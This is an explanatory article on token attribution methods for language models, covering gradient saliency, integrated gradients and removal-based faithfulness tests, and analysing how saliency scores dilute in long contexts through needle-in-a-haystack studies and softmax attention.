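# Finding the tokens that matter in long contexts: gradient saliency, AttnLRP and GIM

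## What token attribution measures and how it is checked

Token attribution estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a language model's output. An attribution method takes a prompt and one chosen output, usually the next token the model produced, and returns a score for every token in the prompt. This is useful in retrieval systems, which place a set of documents before the user's question. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that the model does not directly indicate which part of those documents influenced its answer.

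Gradient saliency came from image classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed differentiating the score of an image class with respect to the pixels, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The same method works for text, with tokens in place of pixels. On short prompts it is a usable guide to which tokens matter, but on long prompts its scores spread over irrelevant text. Two later methods, attention-aware layer-wise relevance propagation (AttnLRP) and Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), alter the backward pass to recover some of the lost signal.

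### From text to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It replaces the token at position $i$ with a vector of numbers called its embedding, $x_i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps as repeated additions to a running vector at each position, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer of the transformer (the standard architecture for these models) computes two updates, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and adds each to the stream.

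Layer normalization precedes each block. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. Llama 2 and other recent models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Either way, the divisor depends on the vector, so doubling the input does not double the output.

Attention is the only place where information moves from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the normalized vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. With these as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

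$$a = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad o = sV,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The entry $a_{ij}$ is an attention score. It can be any real number, and it is large when the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, $s_{ij} = e^{a_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{a_{ik}}$, which are positive and sum to one. (A mask restricts $j$ to positions up to and including $i$.) The output $o$ is then a weighted average of the values. Scores and weights behave differently: raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token, although no other score has moved.

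The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get the logits, which are raw scores for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The output to explain is usually the logit of a single token, written $f(x)$.

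Attention weights are a poor substitute for attribution scores, although they look like importance scores and every forward pass already computes them. A large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, and after a few layers the vector at position $j$ contains information from many other tokens. Huang and Chan (2026) make the general point in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that attention weights need not reflect what a token contributes to the output.

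### Scores from gradients

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ is the rate at which the logit changes as the corresponding entry of the embedding $x_i$ changes, with everything else held fixed. There are two common ways to reduce this vector to one score per token.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest change in the logit from moving $x_i$ a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times this norm. The norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports the output from one that counts against it.

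Gradient × input takes the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$. This signed score is a first-order estimate of how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the embedding shrinks.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with gradients that change along the way. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, for text often the zero embedding, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

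$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They require 20 to 300 gradient computations, while the other two scores require one each.

### A toy model with and without a cap

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model small enough to check by hand. Two investments, $x_1 = 100{,}000$ and $x_2 = 1{,}000$, grow into a total capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. We can treat each investment as a token with a one-dimensional embedding.

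The total is 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment adds nearly ten times as much to the total as an extra dollar in the first. Gradient × input reverses the order, with scores of 105,000 for the first investment and 10,000 for the second. The leave-one-out test, which removes one investment at a time, gives the same scores, because the capital falls by 105,000 without $x_1$ and by 10,000 without $x_2$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives these scores, because the gradient is constant between the baseline and the input.

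Now suppose the fund pays out at most 100,000. The output becomes $\min(C,\, 100{,}000)$, which equals $100{,}000 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100{,}000 - C)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $C$ is 115,000, which is above the cap, so a small change to either investment has no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing $x_1$ still lowers the payout by 90,000, while removing $x_2$ leaves it unchanged because $x_1$ alone exceeds the cap. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from zero to the actual investments and reaches the cap 87% of the way along, so it multiplies both linear scores by 0.87.

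| Model and method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| Capped, gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped, leave-one-out | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Capped, integrated gradients | 91,304 | 8,696 | 100,000 |

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable function of the same shape to argue that the gradient at the input is unsafe as an attribution. The output has risen from 0 to 1, yet the only variable gets a score of zero. The disagreement in the table isn't specific to the numbers used there. Ancona and colleagues prove that these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear, in which case the methods all coincide. One number per feature cannot capture how features interact. A transformer is far from linear because it has the softmax, the divisor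 in layer normalization and the activation function in the MLP, and because attention multiplies computed quantities by each other twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

### Sensitivity, removal and division

The rows of the table correspond to different questions that discussions of "importance" tend to conflate. The gradient norm measures how much the output would change if a token's embedding changed slightly, which is what an attacker looking for the smallest damaging edit needs to know. Someone checking which document an answer depended on instead wants to know what the model would have produced without a given token.

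Leave-one-out measures the effect of removal directly. For language models Liu and colleagues define it on the log-probability of the whole response $R$, given a query $Q$ and a context $C$ made up of pieces $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ (here text spans, not attention weights):

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

A piece can be a token, a sentence or a document. The definition doesn't specify how to remove it, and deleting a token, zeroing its embedding or replacing it with a filler token can give different results.

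A third kind of attribution divides the output value among the tokens so that the shares add up. Integrated gradients does this, as does layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the ancestor of AttnLRP, which uses fixed rules to pass the output value back through the network. The shares describe how the value is divided more than what would happen if a token changed. They depend on the baseline or the rules, and neither has a neutral choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions. They also warn that gradient-based scores are not causal effects unless further assumptions hold, which authors rarely state. The choice of method matters a lot in practice. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction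 was below 0.5.

Removing tokens is the natural way to check attributions, since it changes the input and reruns the model. But removing one token at a time can also miss tokens that matter. In the capped fund example, $x_2$ scores zero only because $x_1$ is still present. Similarly, if a prompt contains the same fact twice and either copy is enough, leave-one-out gives both copies zero. Ancona and colleagues found a related effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Deleting pixels in order of their one-at-a-time effect changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients changed it more. The method that scores best on a removal test can therefore depend on how many features the test removes.

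### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual checks therefore remove tokens in groups. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, proposed the two most common measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its original prediction, and $r$ the set of top-ranked tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

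Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and it should be large if the scores are good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so despite the name, a lower value is better. To avoid depending on one cutoff, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. They also compare the results against those for random scores.

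They preferred this to asking people whether an explanation looks right, because an explanation can be plausible to a human reader without being faithful, that is, without identifying what the model relied on. On their movie reviews, attention weights agreed best with the evidence that annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 on a precision-recall measure against 0.259 for random scores, but their comprehensiveness was 0.129. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text, had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.187, although its agreement score of 0.280 was barely better than random.

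Tests of this kind do not rank the gradient scores consistently. Liu and colleagues zeroed the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens in short passages and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. When Llama-3.2 3B predicted the last word of a passage, their summary score was −1.16 for the gradient norm, −1.12 for gradient × input, −0.69 for integrated gradients and −0.23 for random removal (lower is better). With Gemma-3 4B on German-to-English translation, the order reversed, with integrated gradients scoring −1.34 and the gradient norm −1.06. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, but that evidently does not guarantee faithfulness under removal.

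Tests that remove tokens have faults too. A text with a fifth of its tokens missing is unlike the text the model was trained on, so part of the drop may be the model's reaction to broken input, regardless of which tokens were removed. The measures can also contradict each other. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that explanations that need the fewest removals to flip a prediction may have the worst sufficiency.

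Huang and Chan found a further problem in a softer version of the test, which zeroes embeddings at random but keeps high-scoring tokens more often. A method that gives generally high scores keeps more of the text and therefore does better on the test. They correct for this by rescaling every method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of the input. They also run the test both with attention weights allowed to change after the perturbation and with them held at their original values, which separates the effect of losing a token's content from the effect of the resulting change in attention.

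A more direct check is possible when an experimenter has planted the relevant passage among distractors, which are text chosen to be irrelevant to the answer. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the planted tokens, and the recovery rate measures how many of those tokens rank in the top 10%.

### The cost of removing tokens one by one

Attributions are checked by removing parts of the prompt, but gradients are still useful because scoring every part by removal takes so much computation. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass on the full prompt and another for each piece removed. Liu and colleagues estimate the total at about $2PTN(N-1)$ operations for a model with $P$ parameters and a context of $N$ pieces of $T$ tokens each. Scoring every token separately in a 10,000-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, ten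 thousand times as many as a single pass. Doubling the prompt length quadruples the total. The estimate also leaves out the extra computation that attention requires on long inputs.

A program can avoid about half of this computation by storing and reusing the keys and values for everything before the removed piece, because they don't depend on later tokens. Liu and colleagues achieve speedups above 300-fold by scoring paragraphs before sentences and using a small model in place of the large one. This tradeoff is worthwhile for finding a document or a sentence, but less clearly so for ranking single tokens.

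One backward pass scores every token in the prompt, while removal needs a separate forward pass for each token tested. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed on one workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. At that speed, removing 10,000 tokens one at a time would take eleven and a half minutes, and passes over a prompt that long are slower. Removal is still practical for a few dozen candidates if a faster method has already found the right ones.

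## What happens to gradient scores as the context grows

A backward pass can narrow a long prompt to a few dozen candidate tokens only if its highest scores still fall on the right ones. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) tested this by hiding one sentence in irrelevant text of increasing length. At 10,000 tokens, every existing method it tested assigned more than 90% of its total score to the irrelevant text. But much of that figure follows from the length of the prompt alone, so it is weak evidence about how well the scores rank tokens.

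### A password hidden in irrelevant text

The test adapts the needle-in-a-haystack task, a common way to check whether a model can retrieve a fact from a long context. Each prompt begins with a system instruction to answer briefly from the document below. The document is a long distractor passage from public texts, such as news articles and Wikipedia entries, with the secret message placed somewhere inside it, for example "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'". The prompt ends by asking for the password. The key words are invented, so the model cannot answer from memory.

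Zhang and colleagues first confirm that the model answers correctly. They then score every prompt token for its influence on the output token "Yin", rescale the scores to sum to one, and compute

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on system prompt, message and question}}{\text{score on all tokens}}.$$

Anything outside those three parts counts as error. They place the message at depths from 10% to 90% of the context and average the results.

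For LLaMA-2-7B, the main model in the test, the three parts together make up 7.5% of a 1,000-token prompt, or 75 tokens. The message accounts for only 17 of these in the tokenization that Zhang and colleagues print. A method could therefore get a fairly high hit ratio by scoring the instructions and the question highly, even if it missed the password entirely.

The LLaMA-2 prompts run up to 4,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They compared the gradient norm and gradient × input with several methods of other kinds:

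- Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.
- TokenSHAP reruns the model on sampled subsets of the tokens.
- AtMan suppresses tokens inside the attention computation.
- TDD projects the model's internal states onto its vocabulary.
- AT2 uses ablation experiments to learn how much weight each attention head deserves.

A naive baseline gives every token the same score. The test did not include AttnLRP or GIM, so it provides no direct evidence about either.

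The paper is inconsistent on a few details. The number of methods is seven in the abstract and six in the introduction, apparently because attention rollout is in the plot for LLaMA-2 but missing from the tables. The shortest context is 500 tokens in the description of the test and on the plot, but 100 tokens in the discussion of the results. In the appendix, the gradient norm is defined with the $\ell_2$ norm in one sentence and the $L_1$ norm in the next. These inconsistencies don't affect the overall trend, but they make the exact gradient figures hard to reproduce. The results are averages of three runs without error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may be noise.

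Zhang and colleagues compute the gradient scores by differentiating the probability of the answer token instead of its logit. When the model is almost certain of the answer, the probability is close to its maximum of 1 and small changes to the input barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero for every token. Rescaling the scores to sum to one hides how small they were.

### Gradient scores against an even spread

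The hit ratios below are percentages for single-token answers. The "even spread" column is the naive baseline, and the table includes AT2 because it was usually the best existing method.

| Model | Prompt length | Even spread | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 7.50 | 11.49 | 12.20 | 21.15 |
| | 2,000 | 3.75 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 18.27 |
| | 3,000 | 2.50 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 12.28 |
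| | 4,000 | 1.88 | 2.28 | 1.68 | 6.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 7.20 | 10.22 | 13.58 | 20.43 |
| | 3,000 | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 14.41 |
| | 5,000 | 1.44 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 10.03 |
| | 10,000 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 1.81 | 5.59 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 1,000 | 8.20 | 9.35 | 10.27 | 21.76 |
| | 3,000 | 2.73 | 2.91 | 2.96 | 13.65 |
| | 5,000 | 1.64 | 2.32 | 2.56 | 9.86 |
| | 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.45 | 4.99 |

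On LLaMA-2, the gradient norm's hit ratio fell from 11.5% at 1,000 tokens to 2.3% at 4,000. Gradient × input started slightly higher, dropped much faster between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and finished below the even spread. On the other two models, the two gradient scores were mostly close. When the password spanned several output tokens, the gradient norm's hit ratio fell from 8.4–9.3% at 1,000 tokens to below 2% at 10,000.

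Zhang and colleagues emphasize that every method's accuracy drops steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and that more than 90% of the gradient norm falls on irrelevant text at 10,000. Both statements are correct, but the share on irrelevant text was already between 88.5% and 90.7% at 1,000 tokens. Even attention bias optimization, the remedy they propose, left about 85% on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens.

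### How much of the fall is dilution

A hit ratio can fall a long way without any change in the ranking. Suppose a prompt contains 60 relevant tokens that each score 1, and $n$ distractors that score 0.05 on average and never more than 1. The hit ratio is then

$$\frac{60}{60 + 0.05\,n}.$$

The hit ratio is 60/85, or 71%, with 500 distractors and 60/560, or 11%, with 10,000. Every relevant token still outranks every distractor, so someone reading the list from the top would notice no difference. To keep the hit ratio at 50% with 10,000 distractors, the average distractor would have to score 0.006, less than a hundredth of a relevant token's score.

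Dividing the hit ratio by the even spread gives the average score of a relevant token relative to the average over all tokens, which helps separate dilution from a real loss of contrast. On Mistral, this ratio rose from 1.4 at 1,000 tokens to 1.6 at 10,000 for the gradient norm, and from 1.9 to 2.5 for gradient × input. It also rose slightly for both scores on the distilled Qwen model. Since contrast did not shrink, the drop in the gradient norm's hit ratio on Mistral from 10.2% to 1.2% is entirely due to dilution.

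I think the worse result for gradients is that the contrast was already very low at 1,000 tokens. In the worked example, a relevant token scores 20 times as much as the average distractor, but on Mistral at 1,000 tokens its gradient norm was only about 1.5 times as large. AT2 rose from 2.8 times the average over all tokens to 7.8 times at 10,000 tokens, so a long prompt doesn't have to produce low contrast.

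LLaMA-2 is the exception. Its contrast fell between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, from 1.5 to 1.2 for the gradient norm and from 1.6 to 0.9 for gradient × input. This may be partly because the longest prompts were close to the model's limit of 4,096 tokens.

Dilution is worse when scores cannot cancel. Suppose that 10,000 distractors each score +0.05 or −0.05 at random. Their absolute values sum to 500, but their signed sum is typically only about 5 in size, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. The 60 relevant tokens would still stand out if we added up the signed scores for each passage. This is the favorable case, since real errors may well be correlated and cancel less. Gradient norms are never negative, so their errors add up in full. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs back to passages, includes a baseline that sums gradient norms over each passage,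 and describes the gradient as very noisy.

### When the ranking fails too

A longer context can also worsen the ranking, even if the scores of individual tokens behave as before. If 0.5% of distractors outscore all the relevant tokens, that is two or three distractors out of 500, but 50 out of 10,000. The hit ratio is still the same as with a perfect ranking, as long as the average distractor still scores 0.05.

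| Distractors | Hit ratio | Distractors above the relevant tokens | Relevant tokens in the top 20 | Recovery rate in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71% | 2.5 | 17 or 18 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The last column moves in the opposite direction from the others because a top-10% cutoff becomes more lenient as the prompt grows. With 500 distractors, the top 10% is 56 tokens, too few to include all 60 relevant ones even if the ranking were perfect. With 10,000 distractors, it is 1,006 tokens, so up to 946 distractors could outscore every relevant token without lowering the recovery rate. A long prompt can therefore have a high recovery rate even if none of its 20 highest-scoring tokens are relevant.

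*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery rates on test prompts released with *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), which introduced the attribution method FlashTrace. For retrieval tasks, the recovery rate is the share of the planted sentences' tokens that rank in the top 10% of eligible tokens. A random ranking would recover 10% on average. For tasks where the model follows a chain of variable assignments, the cutoff rises to 20% for chains of six steps and 30% for ten, so results for different chain lengths are not directly comparable. *DeltaTrace* tests AttnLRP but no plain gradient score, and the reverse is true of the password test, so combining the two studies wouldn't show which method ranks tokens better.

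For plain gradients, the best evidence on ranking comes from a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They took long question-answering prompts from the LongBench benchmark, deleted the lowest-scoring tokens and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The result depends only on the order of the scores, so dilution cannot affect it. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B, in percent:

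| Share of tokens deleted | Naive baseline | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 56.0 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 36.2 |
| 97% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.5 |

Deleting the bottom half of the tokens by gradient norm lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the bottom tenth. The gradient ranking is therefore informative despite the poor hit ratios, but it works much less well near the top. When only the top 5% of tokens remained, accuracy was 10% for the gradient norm and 36% for AT2. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the top 5% is 500 tokens, far more than anyone would want to check by removal. Qwen3-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same pattern, and accuracy with the two gradient scores stayed within one percentage point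 throughout.

This experiment has a possible confound. Gradient norms tend to be larger near the end of the prompt, where the question is. If the deletions included question tokens, this tendency alone would keep the question in the prompt and beat the naive baseline, even if the scores identified no evidence in the documents.

### Whether distractors really have no influence

The hit ratio counts every score on a distractor as an error because Zhang and colleagues assume that distractors have no causal influence on the output. They check that the model answers correctly, but this supports only the weaker claim that the distractors don't change which token is most likely. The distractors could still change that token's probability, since each one takes up some attention weight. A direct check would be to delete the distractor passage and compare the probability of "Yin" before and after.

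Other experiments suggest that irrelevant text does have some effect. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) appended rows of dots, which carry no information, to prompts for LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. Accuracy fell by up to 3 percentage points for the base model and up to 10 for the instruction-tuned one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) cites measurements on 18 frontier models whose performance degraded well before their nominal context limits.

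These effects come from the irrelevant text as a whole. Removing a long row of dots restores the lost accuracy, but removing one dot would presumably change almost nothing. A small nonzero score on each distractor is therefore defensible, and a hit ratio of 100% is probably the wrong target. But on Mistral at 10,000 tokens, the gradient norm placed 98.8% of its score on distractors, which is much harder to defend because the model could not have known the password without the message.

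The gradient norm measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token. The output might really be sensitive to a distractor in this way, but the norm would still be a poor guide to what the output depended on. Piskorz and colleagues appended 50 mask tokens, the placeholders that diffusion models fill in, and compared gradient norms across the input. In the base versions of two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, the average normalized score on a mask was 0.282 and 0.234 respectively, while ordinary tokens averaged 0.005 in both. Despite these similar scores, extra masks affected the two models' accuracy very differently. About 20 extra masks lowered Dream's accuracy by 6 percentage points, while extra masks lowered LLaDA's by up to 23.

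### Function words and the ends of the prompt

In Zhang and colleagues' heat map of AT2 scores for a 1,000-token prompt, stray scores on the irrelevant text gather on common function words such as "the" and "of" and on the punctuation between sentences. Zhang and colleagues infer that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that are prominent in the attention pattern from tokens that influence the output. But AT2 scores are built from attention weights, so the map only suggests that gradient scores behave the same way.

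Function words might deserve some of this score. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* proposes that they may act as a chain of anchors, each retaining context from the words around it. But in the models tested, increasing the attention on function words had no consistent effect on the output. An increase of 16–24% had no effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. There were preliminary signs of harm in a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, and mixed effects in OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out.

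Piskorz and colleagues measured the effect of position on gradients directly. They gave models 50 worked examples followed by a test question. Ten examples illustrated the rule the model needed, such as picking the adjective from three words, and the other 40 were distractors that illustrated an unrelated rule about numbers. They shuffled the examples into 30 different orders and computed the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient of the answer's logit. Shuffling puts different examples at each position, so averaging over the orders leaves mostly the effect of position.

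In all the models, both diffusion and left-to-right, the gradient norm was largest near the question and rose again at the start of the prompt, giving a U shape. A related measurement on the diffusion models included the 50 extra masks. In instruction-tuned LLaDA, the last 50 ordinary tokens averaged 0.057, compared with 0.017 for all ordinary tokens. The base version of LLaDA showed no such difference.

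Part of the U shape reflects how models use text at different positions. Left-to-right models are often most accurate when the relevant text is at the beginning or end of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues planted three contradictory passwords in one prompt, the model consistently favored the first. But for the diffusion models, Piskorz and colleagues found that accuracy mostly declined as the relevant examples moved away from the question. They saw no strong benefit from placing those examples at the start, although the gradient norm rose there. That rise therefore seems to come from the gradient itself rather than from how the model uses the text.

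This pattern also affects the password test, because the system prompt at the start and the question at the end both count as relevant. A U-shaped score gets part of its hit ratio from position alone, so the gradient norm's hit ratios may overstate how well it finds the message itself.

Position effects in gradient norms were already visible in older architectures. *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (Qin, Feng and Van Durme, 2022) studied XLNet, which reads a document in segments and carries cached states from one segment to the next. The study used 128 documents of just over 1,000 tokens each, split into segments of 128 tokens. The last segment, where XLNet makes its prediction, received 53.4% of the total gradient norm and the first received less than 0.01%, compared with 12.5% each if the norm were spread evenly over eight segments. There were also small peaks at each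 segment's classification token, a special token that contains no text. On a summarization task with a different architecture, Qin and colleagues found an almost uniform distribution over the source document. This is reasonable for a task that draws on the whole text, so a flat profile is not always a sign of failure.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before the final answer, so they produce much of their own context. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that token-level saliency maps of these traces are noisy, with the signal scattered over many tokens. Its alternative, Step-Saliency, averages the scores over whole reasoning steps.

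The underlying score is not an embedding gradient. For each layer, it multiplies the attention weight from position $t$ to an earlier position $k$ by the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$I_{t \leftarrow k} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left| s^{(h)}_{tk} \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial s^{(h)}_{tk}} \right| ,$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $s^{(h)}_{tk}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at position $t$. This is gradient × input with the attention weight as the input. Like a raw attention weight, it describes position $k$ at that layer and not the original token there.

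Xu and colleagues rescale the scores for each $t$ to sum to one. They then divide the text into the question, the reasoning steps and the final summary, and average the scores over every pair of tokens in two segments. They use absolute values so that positive and negative scores within a step don't cancel. Averaging suppresses the noise, but it can identify an influential step without showing which words in it mattered.

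Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect reasoning traces for the same prompts. In the early layers, the incorrect traces had most of their score on the current step and its neighbors and little on the question, a pattern they call Shallow Lock-in. In the later layers, the scores on the reasoning steps declined in all traces, but they declined faster in the incorrect ones, where the summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. They call this Deep Decay. The same scoring method gave different patterns for correct and incorrect traces, so the concentration on recent text can't be purely an artifact of the method.

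An intervention by Xu and colleagues supports this reading. When attention to the question and earlier steps falls below a threshold, they raise it in the first few layers. In the last few layers, they carry a small summary of each step into the next. This improved accuracy on mathematics, science and coding problems in models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, without retraining. The improvement suggests that the patterns are connected to real errors, but the intervention does not test whether the scores pick out the right steps in a particular trace.

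Scores averaged over steps are still diluted in longer traces. For each generated token, the scores over all earlier tokens sum to one, so the average score per token is lower in a longer trace. If incorrect traces tend to be longer than correct ones, an early step would get a lower average score in the incorrect traces even if the model relied on it equally in both.

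## Where the gradient signal is lost inside the transformer

In the password test, the tokens that mattered scored only slightly higher than irrelevant ones, even at 1,000 tokens. Part of the reason is that the gradient passes through softmaxes, products and normalization layers on its way back from the logit to the embeddings, and each of these can shrink or distort it. Most of these effects depend on how deep the network is or how sharply an attention head focuses, so they occur in short prompts too. Only the dilution of attention weights provably gets worse with length, and it is a real change in the model that a correct attribution should reflect.

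### Two routes through an attention head

Consider a single query in a single head, with attention weights $s_j$ and output $o = \sum_j s_j V_j$. An earlier token can affect this output by two routes: through its value vector $V_j$, or through its key, which helps to determine the weights. With $z$ for the logit, the gradient on the value route is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial V_j} = s_j \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial o}.$$

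The vector $\partial z / \partial o$ is the same for every position, so the length of the gradient with respect to $V_j$ is proportional to the attention weight, regardless of what $V_j$ contains. If distractors receive 77% of the attention weight, they also have 77% of the gradient norm on the values, even if their values add nothing to the logit. Other heads and layers also change the gradient before it reaches the embeddings, but this is one reason the gradient norm shares the faults of attention weights.

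The key route depends on $\partial z/\partial a_j$, the gradient with respect to the attention score. In the password prompt, the value route would carry the word "Yin", while the key route would reflect the words that let the model find it, such as "password" and "Hagazin". When the gradient is lost on the key route, the saliency scores don't show why the model attended to a passage, even if the copied word still gets a high score.

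### Softmax dilution

Suppose that one token's attention score leads all the others by 8, and that the others are equal. With $n$ tokens in the context, its weight is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + n - 1},$$

which is 0.75 at 1,000 tokens, 0.23 at 10,000 and 0.03 at 100,000. The token's own score has not changed, but each additional token adds a positive term to the denominator.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that every head that attends to the whole context must eventually lose its focus in this way. If $\delta$ is the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores, each weight over $n$ tokens lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so all weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$ if the spread stays bounded. The spread stays bounded in a transformer with a finite vocabulary because its layers are continuous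 functions that map bounded inputs to bounded outputs.

The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of the context length at which this happens. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for a variant of attention with scores between $-B$ and $B$, and notes that the bound is informative only when the context is much longer than $e^{2B}$ tokens, which is about 3,000 for $B = 4$ and 9 million for $B = 8$.

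Measured spreads are small enough for dilution to matter at ordinary lengths. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models and found an average spread across heads of 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. A token's lead over the others cannot exceed the spread, so the lead of 8 in the example is more than a typical head would allow. With a spread of 5.69, no token could get more than about 7% of the weight at 4,000 tokens, even if all the others tied for lowest. But some heads can stay sharp over any prompt in common use. The widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, which would allow a weight of 96% even at 100,000 tokens.

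Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. When they tested it on increasingly large sets, its attention weights spread toward an even distribution. The attention weights of heads in the first block of Gemma 2B spread similarly when the model had to find the maximum of a longer sequence.

Other papers report a change in the same direction. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that the target's weight falls strictly with length when attention scores depend only on the distance between positions. Its formula implies that the inverse of the weight grows roughly linearly with length, and straight-line fits to measured weights had $R^2$ values of 0.91 to 0.94. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measured how many of the most-attended positions a model needs to keep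 so that its prediction loss rises by no more than 5%. It scored the same final 128 tokens at every length, so the predictions did not get harder. The number rose with context length in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. At 2,048 tokens of web text, it was 78 for Qwen, 504 for Gemma and 57 for Llama. The study covers only four lengths and does not propose a general law.

A model could offset dilution by raising the relevant token's score as the context grows. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) shows that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the context length. Keeping a weight of 0.75 in the example above would require a lead of 8.0 at 1,000 tokens, 10.3 at 10,000 and 12.6 at 100,000. Fixed attention parameters do not automatically produce this increase.

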